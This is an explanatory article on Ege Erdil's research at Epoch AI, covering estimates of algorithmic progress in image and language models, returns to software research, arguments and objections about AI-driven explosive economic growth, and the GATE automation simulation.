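# Ege Erdil's research at Epoch AI on algorithmic progress, explosive growth and AGI timelines

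## Erdil's work at Epoch AI and the measurement of algorithmic progress

Ege Erdil is a researcher known for quantitative work on how fast artificial intelligence improves and how that could affect the economy. Until 2025 he worked at Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI. Epoch's founding team of seven included Jaime Sevilla and Tamay Besiroglu, and its stated aim was to improve forecasts of AI whose effect on society could match that of the industrial revolution. With Besiroglu, his main co-author, Erdil measured progress in image-recognition software, estimated how much research each gain in software takes, and wrote on whether AI could multiply economic growth. The two also worked with others to build GATE, a simulation of an economy that automates its work. Erdil also published his own forecasts of when AI will replace human workers. He expects AI to bring very fast growth,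 but later than many of his colleagues do.

In April 2025 Besiroglu launched Mechanize with Erdil and Matthew Barnett, another Epoch researcher. The company aims to automate all human work. Dyos (2025) reported in *A tech founder is getting skewered online* that Erdil and Besiroglu would stay at Epoch AI "for another month or so", and that some critics took the move as a sign that Epoch's research had been contributing to the development of more capable AI.

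An AI system's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one operation. More training compute generally produces a better system, and so do better methods. Algorithmic progress is the improvement in methods that lets a model reach the same performance with less compute or data. If a new technique matches last year's accuracy with half the FLOP, a developer using the same amount of compute as last year can train as if that amount had doubled. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by this gain in efficiency. The word "algorithmic" is a little loose here, since *AI software progress*, Epoch AI's current overview of the subject, also counts better training data.

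No instrument measures algorithmic progress directly. Researchers have to infer it from what models of different years achieved with different budgets.

### The computer vision study

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, made that inference for ImageNet, a benchmark in which a program names the object in a photograph. They recorded the year, number of training images, accuracy and training compute of 124 models. Most papers do not report compute, so Erdil and Besiroglu estimated it from the network's architecture and the length of training, or from the hardware and the hours it ran. They took at most three models from any one paper and left out re-implementations of older models, which can benefit from newer software without anybody noticing.

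Accuracy cannot pass 100%, so a straight line through the data would go wrong near the top. Erdil and Besiroglu used the sigmoid function instead, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Leaving out random noise, they modelled accuracy P as the product of two such terms:

P = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = α₁ + α_year × (year − 2012) + α_compute × ln(compute)

D = β₁ + β_year × (year − 2012) + β_data × ln(images)

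C stands for effective compute and D for effective data, both on a logarithmic scale. Because the two terms multiply, a shortage of either one limits accuracy even when the other is plentiful. The yearly coefficients measure algorithmic progress as the amount C or D rises in a year when physical compute and the number of images stay constant.

The dataset had too few models to estimate some of the parameters well, so the researchers gave each parameter a prior, a bell curve that makes extreme values unlikely from the start. Without priors, about 5% of their test runs produced unrealistic values for the effect of data. They calculated error margins by bootstrapping, which means drawing new datasets at random from the original one, refitting the statistical model to each and looking at the spread of the results.

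The fit gave 0.159 for α_year and 0.154 for α_compute. Doubling the compute raises C by 0.154 × ln 2, or about 0.107, while a year of better algorithms raises it by 0.159. Better algorithms therefore match a doubling of compute every 0.107/0.159 ≈ 0.67 years, a doubling time of 8 months. The "nine months" that later authors quote is the mean of the bootstrapped values, 8.95 months, with a 95% interval from 3.55 to 25.4. The mean is above 8 months because the doubling time is inversely proportional to α_year, so a few resampled datasets with a weak yearly trend give very long doubling times and pull up the average.

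The paper also puts the growth of effective compute at "100.96% each year". This figure, the ratio of α_year to α_compute, is a continuously compounded rate, so effective compute grows by a factor of e^1.0096, or about 2.74, each year. That is consistent with a doubling about every eight months, not once a year as the percentage might suggest. One doubling a year would be a continuously compounded rate of 69%.

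Dividing the credit for better accuracy among algorithms, compute and data is harder, because the result depends on the order in which one replaces the old inputs with the new. Erdil and Besiroglu used Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages over all possible orders. Between AlexNet, the network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, and the later ResNeXt-101, algorithms account for 70.6% of the gain and compute for 29.3%. Between ResNeXt-101 and BiT-L, which had far more training images, the shares are 24.9% for algorithms, 49.8% for compute and 25.4% for data. Across all the pairs of models, algorithms contributed between 25% and 70% and compute roughly 30% to 50%. In its own summary, Epoch AI rounded the shares to 45% each for algorithms and compute and 10% for data.

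The algorithmic gains mostly saved compute rather than data. The yearly trend in effective data was small, at 0.019, with an interval that includes zero. In the Shapley analysis, compute-saving advances explained four to eleven times as much of the improvement as data-saving ones.

### The disagreement with Hernandez and Brown

Two years earlier, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown had estimated a much slower rate of progress. They re-implemented 15 well-known models and measured how little compute each newer design needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. The compute required had fallen 44-fold, halving every 16 months.

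Erdil and Besiroglu objected that the result depends on the accuracy threshold chosen. They estimate a halving time of 7.72 months for an accuracy of 60%, 6.71 months for 80%, 5.35 months for 84%, and 0.67 months for 88%. Under their fitted coefficients, the data term is about 0.86 with AlexNet's 1.28 million images and the methods of 2012, so no amount of compute would have raised accuracy to 88%. Near such a ceiling, a slight improvement in method replaces an enormous amount of compute, which makes the estimated halving time much shorter.

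This is a good argument against reading too much into any single threshold, but it does not explain Hernandez and Brown's figure of 16 months. At AlexNet's accuracy of about 63%, the estimates are still between 7 and 8 months, about half that figure. Erdil and Besiroglu also suggested that re-implementing old models with modern software libraries gives them some of the improvements the comparison was supposed to detect. That reason seems weaker than it sounds, because both studies set out to count operations, and a faster library can run the same number of operations in less time. In any case, the two results are compatible, since 16 months is well inside the interval from 3.55 to 25.4 months.

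That interval is wide for reasons that more computation would not fix. The dataset was small, and most of its models came from the later years. The fitting procedure had several local optima, which were quite different sets of coefficients that matched the data about equally well. Depending on the version of the model, between 2% and 5% of the bootstrap runs ended in a different one. Erdil and Besiroglu assumed a constant yearly rate of progress, but they warned readers not to conclude that the pace had been steady, because their data could not settle the question.

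### Language models and the effect of scale

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues applied the method used for ImageNet classifiers to language models. They measured how well 231 models from 2012 to 2023 predicted standard texts. They started from a known scaling law, in which prediction error falls as a power of model size and of the amount of training text, and let the effective amount of each grow exponentially with the calendar year. After comparing about 90 versions of this equation, they found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3). That is a factor of 2.7 a year, practically the same as for images.

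In language models, however, compute accounted for 60% to 95% of the improvement and algorithms for only 5% to 40%, because training budgets had grown even faster than efficiency. If the estimated rate of algorithmic progress held from 2014 to 2023, better algorithms would be worth 22,000 times as much compute. Ho and colleagues were wary of this number. They found no gain of even 10,000 times in their data, and they pointed out that some innovations help only in large models.

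Their equation also treats every developer in a given year as equally skilled, which is untrue. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows that this can bias the estimates, because developers choose their budgets knowing how good their methods are. If developers with the best methods use smaller datasets because they can compete without large ones, a regression will underestimate the effect of scale and overestimate progress over time. If they use the largest datasets, it will do the opposite. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year was estimated as 93% in the first case and 16.5% in the second.

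One piece of evidence suggests that the 2024 study overestimates progress. It put the exponent on training data at about 0.04, whereas controlled experiments put it at about 0.37. Because this exponent is in the denominator of the rate of progress, a value that is too low makes progress look too fast. Whitfill initially concluded that the study overstates progress about ninefold, which would stretch the 8.4 months to more than six years. He did not insist on the figure, because the two kinds of study differ in many other respects. But the problem affects nearly every estimate that relies on models other people chose to train, including the ImageNet study's.

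Experiments avoid the difficulty because the experimenter sets the algorithm and the amount of compute separately. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models, replaced modern components with older ones, and measured how much extra compute each replacement required. Together, the modern components reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9 compared with an older type of network, while multiplying their separate effects would have given 21.7. Including published estimates for other innovations still left the total under 100, far below 22,000.

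Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the missing progress to a difference in how two architectures respond to scale. The transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, gains more from added compute than the LSTM, the recurrent network it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a lenient level of prediction error, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these trends to 2023 compute budgets of about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, where the change of architecture improves efficiency by a factor of 352. The Chinchilla rule of 2022, which divides compute better between model size and data, adds a factor of 3.7, and everything else adds 2.6. The combined gain is about 3,360, and on a logarithmic scale the transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 88% of it.

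If this is right, much of the measured yearly progress came from growing budgets that made fuller use of two inventions, not from a steady stream of new ones. The measured rate then depends heavily on which model is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues described a series of ever larger modern models whose advantage over the LSTM grows by 63% a year, while their advantage over a plain transformer stays at a factor of two. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that when progress depends on scale, better algorithms may add much more capability for a developer with a large fixed compute budget than for one with a small fixed budget.

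The evidence for scale dependence is thin. Anson Ho, lead author of the 2024 study, observed in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that the LSTM runs had used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the conclusion rests on an extrapolation over five orders of magnitude. He also granted that Whitfill's criticism of his own paper might be devastating. Yet his best guess for the rate of algorithmic progress had risen since 2024 to a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. This estimate includes post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant or a reasoning system, and he suspected that most of the gain came from better data. The piece gives Ho's personal view, not Epoch AI's.

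Other recent estimates are much higher or much lower. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of AI, tracks the model that needs the least training compute to reach each level of capability after another model has already reached it. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, holds data and model size fixed and gets a factor of only 1.6. The table converts all of these estimates into yearly factors.

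| Estimate | What it measures | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | ImageNet, at AlexNet's accuracy | 1.7× |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | ImageNet, all accuracies | 2.5× to 2.7× (95% interval 1.4× to 10×) |
| Ho and colleagues | Language models, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7× (95% interval 1.8× to 6.4×) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Language models, with compute growing as it did | 2.1× |
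| Gundlach | Language models, fixed data and size | 1.6× |
| Epoch AI (Ho's guess) | All training, including post-training | 10× (80% interval 2× to 50×) |
| MIRI | Catching up with an existing capability | 60× |

The estimates differ partly because the rate is uncertain and partly because they measure different things. A firm that copies a known capability can train on the leader's outputs, and it spends far less than the leader did. The slow rates are closer to the progress that new algorithms alone would produce if nobody enlarged the models or improved the data.

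### How much research each gain takes

A yearly rate leaves out what people spent to achieve it. If the number of researchers has to keep growing merely to sustain the pace, then progress is getting more expensive, and a forecast needs to know how fast. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, approached this with an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

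(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

A is the efficiency of the software, I is the research effort that goes into it, and θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how much harder the next proportional gain becomes as efficiency rises. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort at any one moment speeds up progress; a value below 1 means researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The ratio r = λ/β is the return to research effort.

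For A to grow at a constant rate, the rise in I^λ must exactly cancel the fall in A^(−β), so λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of efficiency. In that case, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, so that effort rises in proportion to their own efficiency. The growth rate of A then varies as A^(λ−β), which rises without limit if r exceeds 1 and falls towards zero if r is below 1. This is why the dispute over a software-only singularity, meaning runaway progress without additional hardware, centres on r.

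Erdil and colleagues had good data for only one kind of software, the chess engine Stockfish. Its developers publish the gain in playing strength from each version and the number of tests they run every day, which gave the researchers 255 observations of efficiency and a daily record of effort. Adding a small neural network for judging positions produced a sudden jump in 2020, so the researchers fitted a random process that allows for jumps. For the other four fields they had one observation each, an average rate of progress over several years, which they combined with a count of the people publishing on the subject.

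| Field | Return to research effort (r) | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Chess engine (Stockfish) | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logical puzzles) | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

The ranges for the last four fields run from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Only the range for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1, and it rests on the least precise data. The authors took a remark in another paper that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware, and combined it with the two-year doubling time of Moore's law. For computer vision, they used the nine-month estimate from Erdil and Besiroglu's earlier study but left out its interval of 4 to 25 months. With only one observation, they also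 could not test whether the equation fits the field.

Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the testing effort by 23%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives r ≈ 2.4, almost three times the fitted value, but this shortcut is valid only when both quantities have settled into steady growth. The fitted value may also be biased, because volunteers may run more tests when progress looks easy, and Erdil and his coauthors found no way to correct for that. When they applied the same approach to productivity in the whole American economy, they got about 0.25, far below any of the software figures, and the evidence that research effort had any effect was weak (p = 0.13).

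Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gave chess the most weight and judged that the evidence did not strongly support a runaway in software alone. It added that the equation counts only thinking as research effort. If progress also takes large experiments, and better software does not make them much cheaper, the equation overstates the case for a runaway. Erdil's later simulation, *GATE* (2025), nonetheless takes a return of 1.25 from this work as its default.

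Scale dependence also complicates these estimates. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) rejects the usual model of capability as algorithms multiplied by compute. If past innovations worked mainly at large scale, much better algorithms bring limited gains until there is enough training compute to exploit them. In that case, estimates that credit all efficiency gains to researchers set r too high. Ho also saw a reason to revise r upward, since the faster progress he now believes in would raise it several-fold.

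*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) estimated the return on efficiency research at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52, using Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate of the yearly rate of efficiency gains among others. That rate contributed more to the uncertainty about runaway progress than all the other inputs combined, and published estimates of it still differ by a factor of ten.

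## The theoretical case for explosive growth and the objections to it

The return to research effort matters for the whole economy as well as for software. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) review the arguments for and against the idea that AI could make the economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now. Advanced economies now grow by about 3% a year. They call growth explosive when gross world product (GWP), the world's total output, exceeds 130% of its highest earlier level in a given year, so a rapid recovery from a disaster does not count.

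The case depends on AI being able to replace human labour flexibly across most or all of the economy, including physical work. The AI does not have to be more intelligent than people. Labour is the most important input in production and the one that investment cannot increase. Economists call an input accumulable if investment can enlarge its stock, as it can with machines, and AI of this kind would make labour accumulable.

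Erdil and Besiroglu judged explosive growth this century "about as likely as not", which means 33% to 66% on their scale. Their introduction gives even odds that widespread automation will happen and that explosive growth will follow. Their closing discussion gives the same odds for explosive growth if near-complete automation arrives. The two probabilities can both fall within that range, but the second must be higher because it assumes automation. They consider any estimate below 20% for the second probability unreasonably low.

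### Three ways to reach 30% growth

The first argument is that an economy with AI workers would have increasing returns, meaning that doubling all its inputs would more than double its output. Erdil and Besiroglu write output as

Y = A × K^β

A is the level of technology, and K is the stock of capital, which now includes the AI systems that do the work. If β is 1, doubling the capital doubles output, as one would expect from building an exact copy of every factory and office. Technology improves according to the same research equation as in the study of software, but here φ, not β, is the exponent for how much harder new ideas become to find. The return to research effort is therefore λ/φ.

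Growth speeds up without limit if λ/φ + β > 1. If output, capital and research spending all grow by 3% a year, and λ/φ is about 0.32, as Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated for the American economy, technology improves by about 1% a year. If β is 1, capital contributes another 3%, so output grows by 4%, faster than the inputs. Investing that output makes the inputs grow faster too, and the growth rate rises again. With this estimate of λ/φ, β only has to exceed 0.68 for growth to keep accelerating. In today's economy, capital has an exponent of about 0.3, and labour, which investment cannot increase, has the other 0.7. λ/φ + β is then about 0.62, which is below the threshold of 1. With the weaker return of about 0.25 that Erdil and his coauthors found for the American economy, β would have to exceed 0.75.

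In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*, Besiroglu said this argument persuades him most, because the theory also fits history. For thousands of years more food meant more people, more people had more ideas, and growth accelerated. When richer societies stopped having more children, this feedback loop broke and growth settled near the rate of population growth. However, the data for early history are poor, and Erdil and Besiroglu give some weight to rival theories in which institutions matter more. The equation also implies infinite output in a finite time, so it must fail at some point, and it doesn't show where the acceleration would end.

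The second argument does without new technology altogether. AI workers replace human ones, and people invest a share s of output in more AI workers and other capital. Erdil and Besiroglu set the model to match the American economy of 2019. Ignoring wear and obsolescence, it grows each year by about 1,262 × s × c^(−0.7), where c is the cost in dollars of an AI system that does one person's work. Growth reaches 30% if

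c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

To estimate c, they used Joseph Carlsmith's best guess that the human brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP per second, or about 3 × 10^22 a year. Hardware at the time supplied about 2 × 10^18 FLOP a year for each dollar, which puts an AI worker at $15,000. The required saving rate is then about 0.2, close to what Western countries have historically saved. But Carlsmith's estimate was very uncertain. If the brain performs 10^16 FLOP per second, an AI worker costs $150,000 and the saving rate has to be 1, so people would have to invest everything they produced. If hardware prices keep halving every 2.5 years, as Erdil and Besiroglu assume, they fall tenfold in a little over eight years and offset the difference.

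The calculation also favours AI by assuming software as efficient as the brain and leaving out the cost of robots and the effect of enormous demand on chip prices. If equipment loses about 30% of its value a year, the required saving rate doubles to 0.4, a level that some East Asian countries have reached. That seems the more realistic requirement, since Erdil and Besiroglu's own estimate of hardware costs assumes that a chip lasts only three years. Delays in investment could also cut growth to about 60% of the predicted rate, from 30% to less than 20%. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this reduction small compared with the uncertainty in the other numbers. They trust the calculation's result less than the one from increasing returns, but it shows that rapid growth does not depend entirely on AI making discoveries.

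The third argument allows people to remain essential in some jobs. Suppose that AI makes the results of most tasks practically unlimited, while a share f still needs the old inputs. Output then rises once, by a factor of

f^((1−ρ)/ρ)

The parameter ρ describes how badly a shortage of one task holds back the rest. It corresponds to an elasticity of substitution σ = 1/(1−ρ), which measures how easily one task can replace another. If f is 0.1 and ρ is −1, abundance in the automated tasks raises output tenfold. Moving all the freed workers and equipment into the remaining tenth of tasks raises output another tenfold, for a total of 100-fold. Growth averages at least 30% a year only if this increase takes less than about 18 years.

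| Share of tasks not automated (f) | ρ | σ | Rise in output | Longest period that averages 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1 | 0.50 | 100-fold | 17.6 years |
| 10% | −2 | 0.33 | 32-fold | 13.2 years |
| 25% | −1 | 0.50 | 16-fold | 10.6 years |
| 25% | −2 | 0.33 | 8-fold | 7.9 years |

A slower transition could still include single years of growth above 30%. Erdil and Besiroglu nonetheless consider this the weakest of their arguments. Nobody has good evidence about f, and AI would not be unlimited. They estimate that all the computing hardware in the world at the time could have run at most 100 million simulated workers.

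### Nine objections

Erdil and Besiroglu rated how likely each objection was to block explosive growth. "Unlikely" means a 10% to 33% chance, and "very unlikely" means 1% to 10%.

Erdil and Besiroglu thought regulation was unlikely to block explosive growth, though they took the possibility seriously. Training advanced AI requires large data centres that governments can find, and Besiroglu pointed out that only one company makes the lithography machines used for advanced chips and practically only one makes the chips. Governments could restrict large training runs, keep AI out of courts and hospitals, or limit the data that developers may use. But the economic and military rewards would tempt countries to defect from any agreement. Better algorithms would also keep reducing the compute needed for a given system, by half every nine months according to their earlier estimate, so enforcement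 would require more and more surveillance. They expected something like nuclear arms control, which slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it.

Their historical example is Britain, which from the 1780s to the 1840s banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting key machines. Smugglers got workers, machines and blueprints out anyway. The comparison is imperfect because Britain was trying to keep its industry to itself, not to slow it down. Rich countries have, however, given up a useful technology at home in the case of nuclear power. Besiroglu replied on Hear This Idea that energy accounts for only about 5% of payments to inputs, against 65% to 70% for labour, so countries gave up far less than they would by giving up AI. He thought that if regulation did succeed, it would probably be through an early ban on large training runs, before anyone had seen what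 the systems were worth.

Land, energy or some other input that people cannot quickly expand might hold output back. After farming began, growth rates rose by about one and a half orders of magnitude (factors of ten) before population growth stopped keeping up with output. Erdil and Besiroglu used that single precedent to calculate a 40% chance that another such obstacle appears before growth rises by one more order of magnitude. The candidates they examined looked less serious. The sunlight reaching Earth carries roughly 10,000 times as much energy as people use, and built-up areas cover only about 1.5% of habitable land. Output could grow nearly a hundredfold even without any gain in efficiency. It is harder to establish how fast people could put these resources to use. As evidence on speed, Erdil and Besiroglu cited China, which sustained growth of about 10% a year and peaked at about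 15%. Explosive growth would require twice that peak rate worldwide. They judged it "unlikely" that such an obstacle would block explosive growth, with a probability well below 40%.

Automation would be too slow for explosive growth if some tasks needed far more compute or data to automate than others. A 10,000-fold increase in output spread evenly over 80 years is only about 12% growth a year. Robotics is the most plausible cause of such a delay. Erdil and Besiroglu replied that the largest published estimate of the gap between AI's first noticeable effects on the economy and full automation is about ten orders of magnitude of training compute, which they expected developers to cross in 30 to 40 years at the slowest. A 10,000-fold increase takes 35 years at 30% a year, so their slowest case is close to the threshold for explosive growth.

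They also pointed out that growth would be uneven. When tasks depend on one another, most of the gain comes from automating the last few, because that removes the remaining bottlenecks. If AI takes over 1% of today's tasks every year, growth is slow at first and extremely fast near completion. This reply is convincing only if AI eventually automates all the tasks. The authors rated slow automation unlikely to block explosive growth, but found it more compelling than most of the other objections.

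Alignment is the problem of making AI systems act as their developers intend. If it remains unsolved, companies may not dare to use AI widely, or may have people make important decisions and check the results. In the authors' model, this has the same effect as raising f, the share of tasks left to people. If that share is a quarter and the elasticity is as low as one third, output rises only eightfold, and the authors accept that this could rule out explosive growth. They consider both numbers pessimistic, although they admit that alignment problems make the first more believable. They again rate the objection "unlikely" to block explosive growth.

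The remaining objections received shorter answers.

| Objection | Reply by Erdil and Besiroglu | Chance that it blocks explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Research is harder than expected | More AI workers could raise growth to 30% even without new technology | Very unlikely |
| Statistics miss the growth | Later revisions of GDP figures show little systematic error, and by one estimate free online content would add only 0.03 percentage points a year to American growth | Unlikely |
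| People prefer work done by people | If this applies to 5% to 10% of tasks, output can still rise 1,000- to 10,000-fold | Very unlikely |
| Computers and electricity did not accelerate growth | Neither made labour accumulable | Very unlikely |
| Physical laws limit production | People use about 0.01% of the energy that reaches Earth, so the limits are far away | Very unlikely |

Each of the nine objections has a small probability of blocking explosive growth, but the combined probability could be large. If the objections were independent, the labels would imply a 9% to 57% chance that none of them blocks it. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that they are not independent. Several depend on the same low elasticity of substitution. If large numbers of AI workers are good general problem solvers, they will find ways around many obstacles at once; otherwise, several obstacles will probably hold. This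 makes it more likely that all nine objections fail, and helps explain how Erdil and Besiroglu arrive at even odds of explosive growth.

### Economists who expect much less

Many economists expect AI to have only small effects. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2025) estimated the gain by multiplying the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on each. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), his estimate was no more than 0.66% over ten years for total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital. Allowing for tasks that are hard for AI to learn brought this below 0.53%. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula with different inputs, according to the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*. They forecast a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's estimate,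 according to Jones and Tonetti (2026) in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*

A reader can accept all of Erdil and Besiroglu's equations and still agree with Acemoglu's estimate for the next ten years. His formula adds up savings on tasks that AI can help with over that period, and does not describe an economy that can buy more AI workers. Many different growth models give similar results if AI replaces human labour, but they cannot show whether or when developers will build such AI.

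Jones and Tonetti present a more direct challenge, since they too consider full automation. They call tasks weak links because the scarcest one limits total output. They calculate that if AI became infinitely productive at a set of cognitive tasks that now account for a third of American GDP, GDP would rise by only 18%. They use the same formula as Erdil and Besiroglu do for their one-time jump, but assume that workers and equipment stay in their current tasks. If all the freed resources moved to the other tasks, the gain would be nearly 80%, which is still far from explosive. Besiroglu himself said that automating remote work, which made up about 30% of the American economy in the estimates he had seen, would not be enough for many of his arguments.

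Erdil and Besiroglu took their range for the elasticity σ, 0.45 to 0.87, from estimates of how easily capital replaces labour. Jones and Tonetti assume 0.3 between tasks, and they point out that the two quantities differ, since companies also respond to higher wages by automating more tasks. This is a real weakness in the case for a large one-time jump, because with σ at 0.3 and a tenth of tasks left to people, output rises 27-fold instead of 100-fold. *GATE*, the later simulation, also uses a single fixed parameter to describe dependencies between tasks.

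Jones and Tonetti then simulated the future, letting workers move between tasks and automation speed up research. When machines improve at the average pace of past decades, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) sums up their outlook as an explosion that might be detectable some time after 2100. When all machines improve as fast as computers have, growth is close to 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. This faster scenario falls well within the century Erdil and Besiroglu had in mind. The disagreement is thus mainly about how quickly automation spreads, and the historical evidence for that is weak. Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by asking ChatGPT when machines had taken over each task on a long list, which they themselves call a "heroic measurement".

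Other economists look for the bottleneck in particular kinds of work. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of computers inverting matrices quickly while people still decide which matrix to invert. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that the real limit is the cost of having people verify AI's output. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, expects smaller gains than computers brought, and cites an adjusted measure on which US labour productivity grew only 0.2% in the year to the end of 2025. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, found that AI's effect on total productivity appears small so far. But most companies were using AI lightly or not at all, which is far from the condition Erdil and Besiroglu set.

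Theorists also disagree about how much of the economy AI has to take over to produce explosive growth. Trammell and Korinek concluded from a review of growth models that automating all production would dramatically raise growth even without automated research, while automating research alone might not. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research fields that speed each other up, with higher output funding more research. In a simple simulation, automating all software research and just 5% of other sectors made growth infinite within six years. Bottlenecks did not change this result if automation advanced quickly enough.

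Even economists who expect a great deal from AI usually forecast near-term growth of less than 30% a year. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) includes an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and GDP then grows by 15% a year. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) describe themselves as extremely bullish about what AI will be able to do, but they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline. Their forecast doesn't extend to 2080 or 2100, so it could be right even if growth becomes explosive later in the century.

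## The GATE simulation of automation and growth

Erdil and Besiroglu's review gives conditions for explosive growth but hardly any dates. To get dates, a forecaster also has to assume how much people will invest in AI, how much work that investment will automate, and when. Erdil started a project at Epoch AI to combine these assumptions in one simulation. He wrote the resulting paper, *GATE*, as first author with eight others. Epoch AI released it in March 2025 with a website where anyone can change the assumptions and rerun the model.

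GATE stands for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model. One part of the model calculates how much computing capacity an investment buys, and another calculates what share of human tasks that capacity can automate. The third is a semi-endogenous growth model, in which research drives technology and each further advance takes more research. The simulation calculates investment rather than taking it as an input from the user. An imaginary decision-maker, whom economists call a social planner, divides each year's output between consumption and investment to give a typical household the most satisfaction over the long run. By default, the planner knows in advance exactly how AI will develop.

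Research in GATE improves only chips and AI software. The team kept all other technology constant because otherwise output could grow without limit and the planner's problem would become very hard to solve. GATE therefore leaves out the argument from increasing returns and tests whether an increase in AI workers is enough to make growth take off.

### How investment becomes output

The planner can buy chips, pay for research on better chips, or pay for research on better software. Software efficiency S starts at 1 in 2025 and follows nearly the same equation as in Erdil's study of chess engines:

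(1/S) × dS/dt = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ × Λ

I is now spending in dollars. Λ falls from 1 to 0 as S approaches a ceiling, which is 10,000 by default. An equation of the same form governs H, the number of operations a year that one dollar of hardware can perform. The world's stock of physical compute, Q, then changes by

dQ/dt = (I_q × H) − 0.3Q

I_q is the value of newly installed chips, and 0.3 is the share of the old stock lost each year to failure and obsolescence. Effective compute is Q × S, apart from a distant limit set by waste heat. Better software improves every chip already installed, but better hardware helps only when someone buys new chips.

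Chip factories take about two years to build, so a sudden rush of orders drives up costs. The team represented this with adjustment costs. If the chips installed in a year equal a fraction x of the existing stock, their average cost is

((2x + 1)^4 − 1) / 8x

times the normal price. Installing a tenth of the existing stock in a year costs about 1.3 times the normal price per chip. Installing half of it costs 3.75 times as much, and installing an amount equal to the whole stock costs ten times as much.

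The planner uses effective compute either to train AI or to run it. The share of tasks that AI can do, f, stays at 10% until training compute C reaches a threshold C₀. It then rises in proportion to the logarithm of C until AI can do everything, at C₁:

f = 0.1 + 0.9 × (log C − log C₀) / (log C₁ − log C₀)

By default, C₁ is 10^36.5 effective FLOP and C₀ is about 10^30.6, while the largest training run at the start is 5 × 10^25. Between the two thresholds, each tenfold increase in C automates roughly another 15% of tasks. C includes a bonus for letting AI systems compute for longer on each task, which can make a training run count as up to 316 times larger. But if a task would normally need a training run ten times larger than the existing one, running AI on it takes 100 times the usual compute.

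The compute left for running AI determines the number of digital workers. One digital worker needs 10^15 FLOP a year on the easiest task and 10^24 on the hardest. The 10^28 FLOP a year available at the start would supply only 10,000 workers for the hardest task, even if AI could already do it. Human and digital workers then produce output together:

W = (∫ W_i^ρ di)^(1/ρ)

Y = A × W^0.65 × K^0.35

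W_i is the number of workers of both kinds on task i, and the integral combines all tasks into one quantity of work, W. K is ordinary capital and A is the constant level of other technology. The parameter ρ has the same meaning as in Erdil and Besiroglu's review, and its default of −0.65 corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6. Part of the output Y pays for more chips and research, and the loop repeats.

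### The default run

The GATE result that drew the most attention is world growth of 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho, who both worked on GATE, confirm in *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025) that this is the default output, but call it "extremely unlikely" to turn out correct. In the default run, growth exceeds 20% a year once AI can do about 30% of tasks, and passes 30%, the threshold for explosive growth, when AI can do 50% to 70%. Full automation comes later, in 2035 or 2040 according to the economist Seth Benzell, who tried the website with Andrey Fradkin for their podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (2025).

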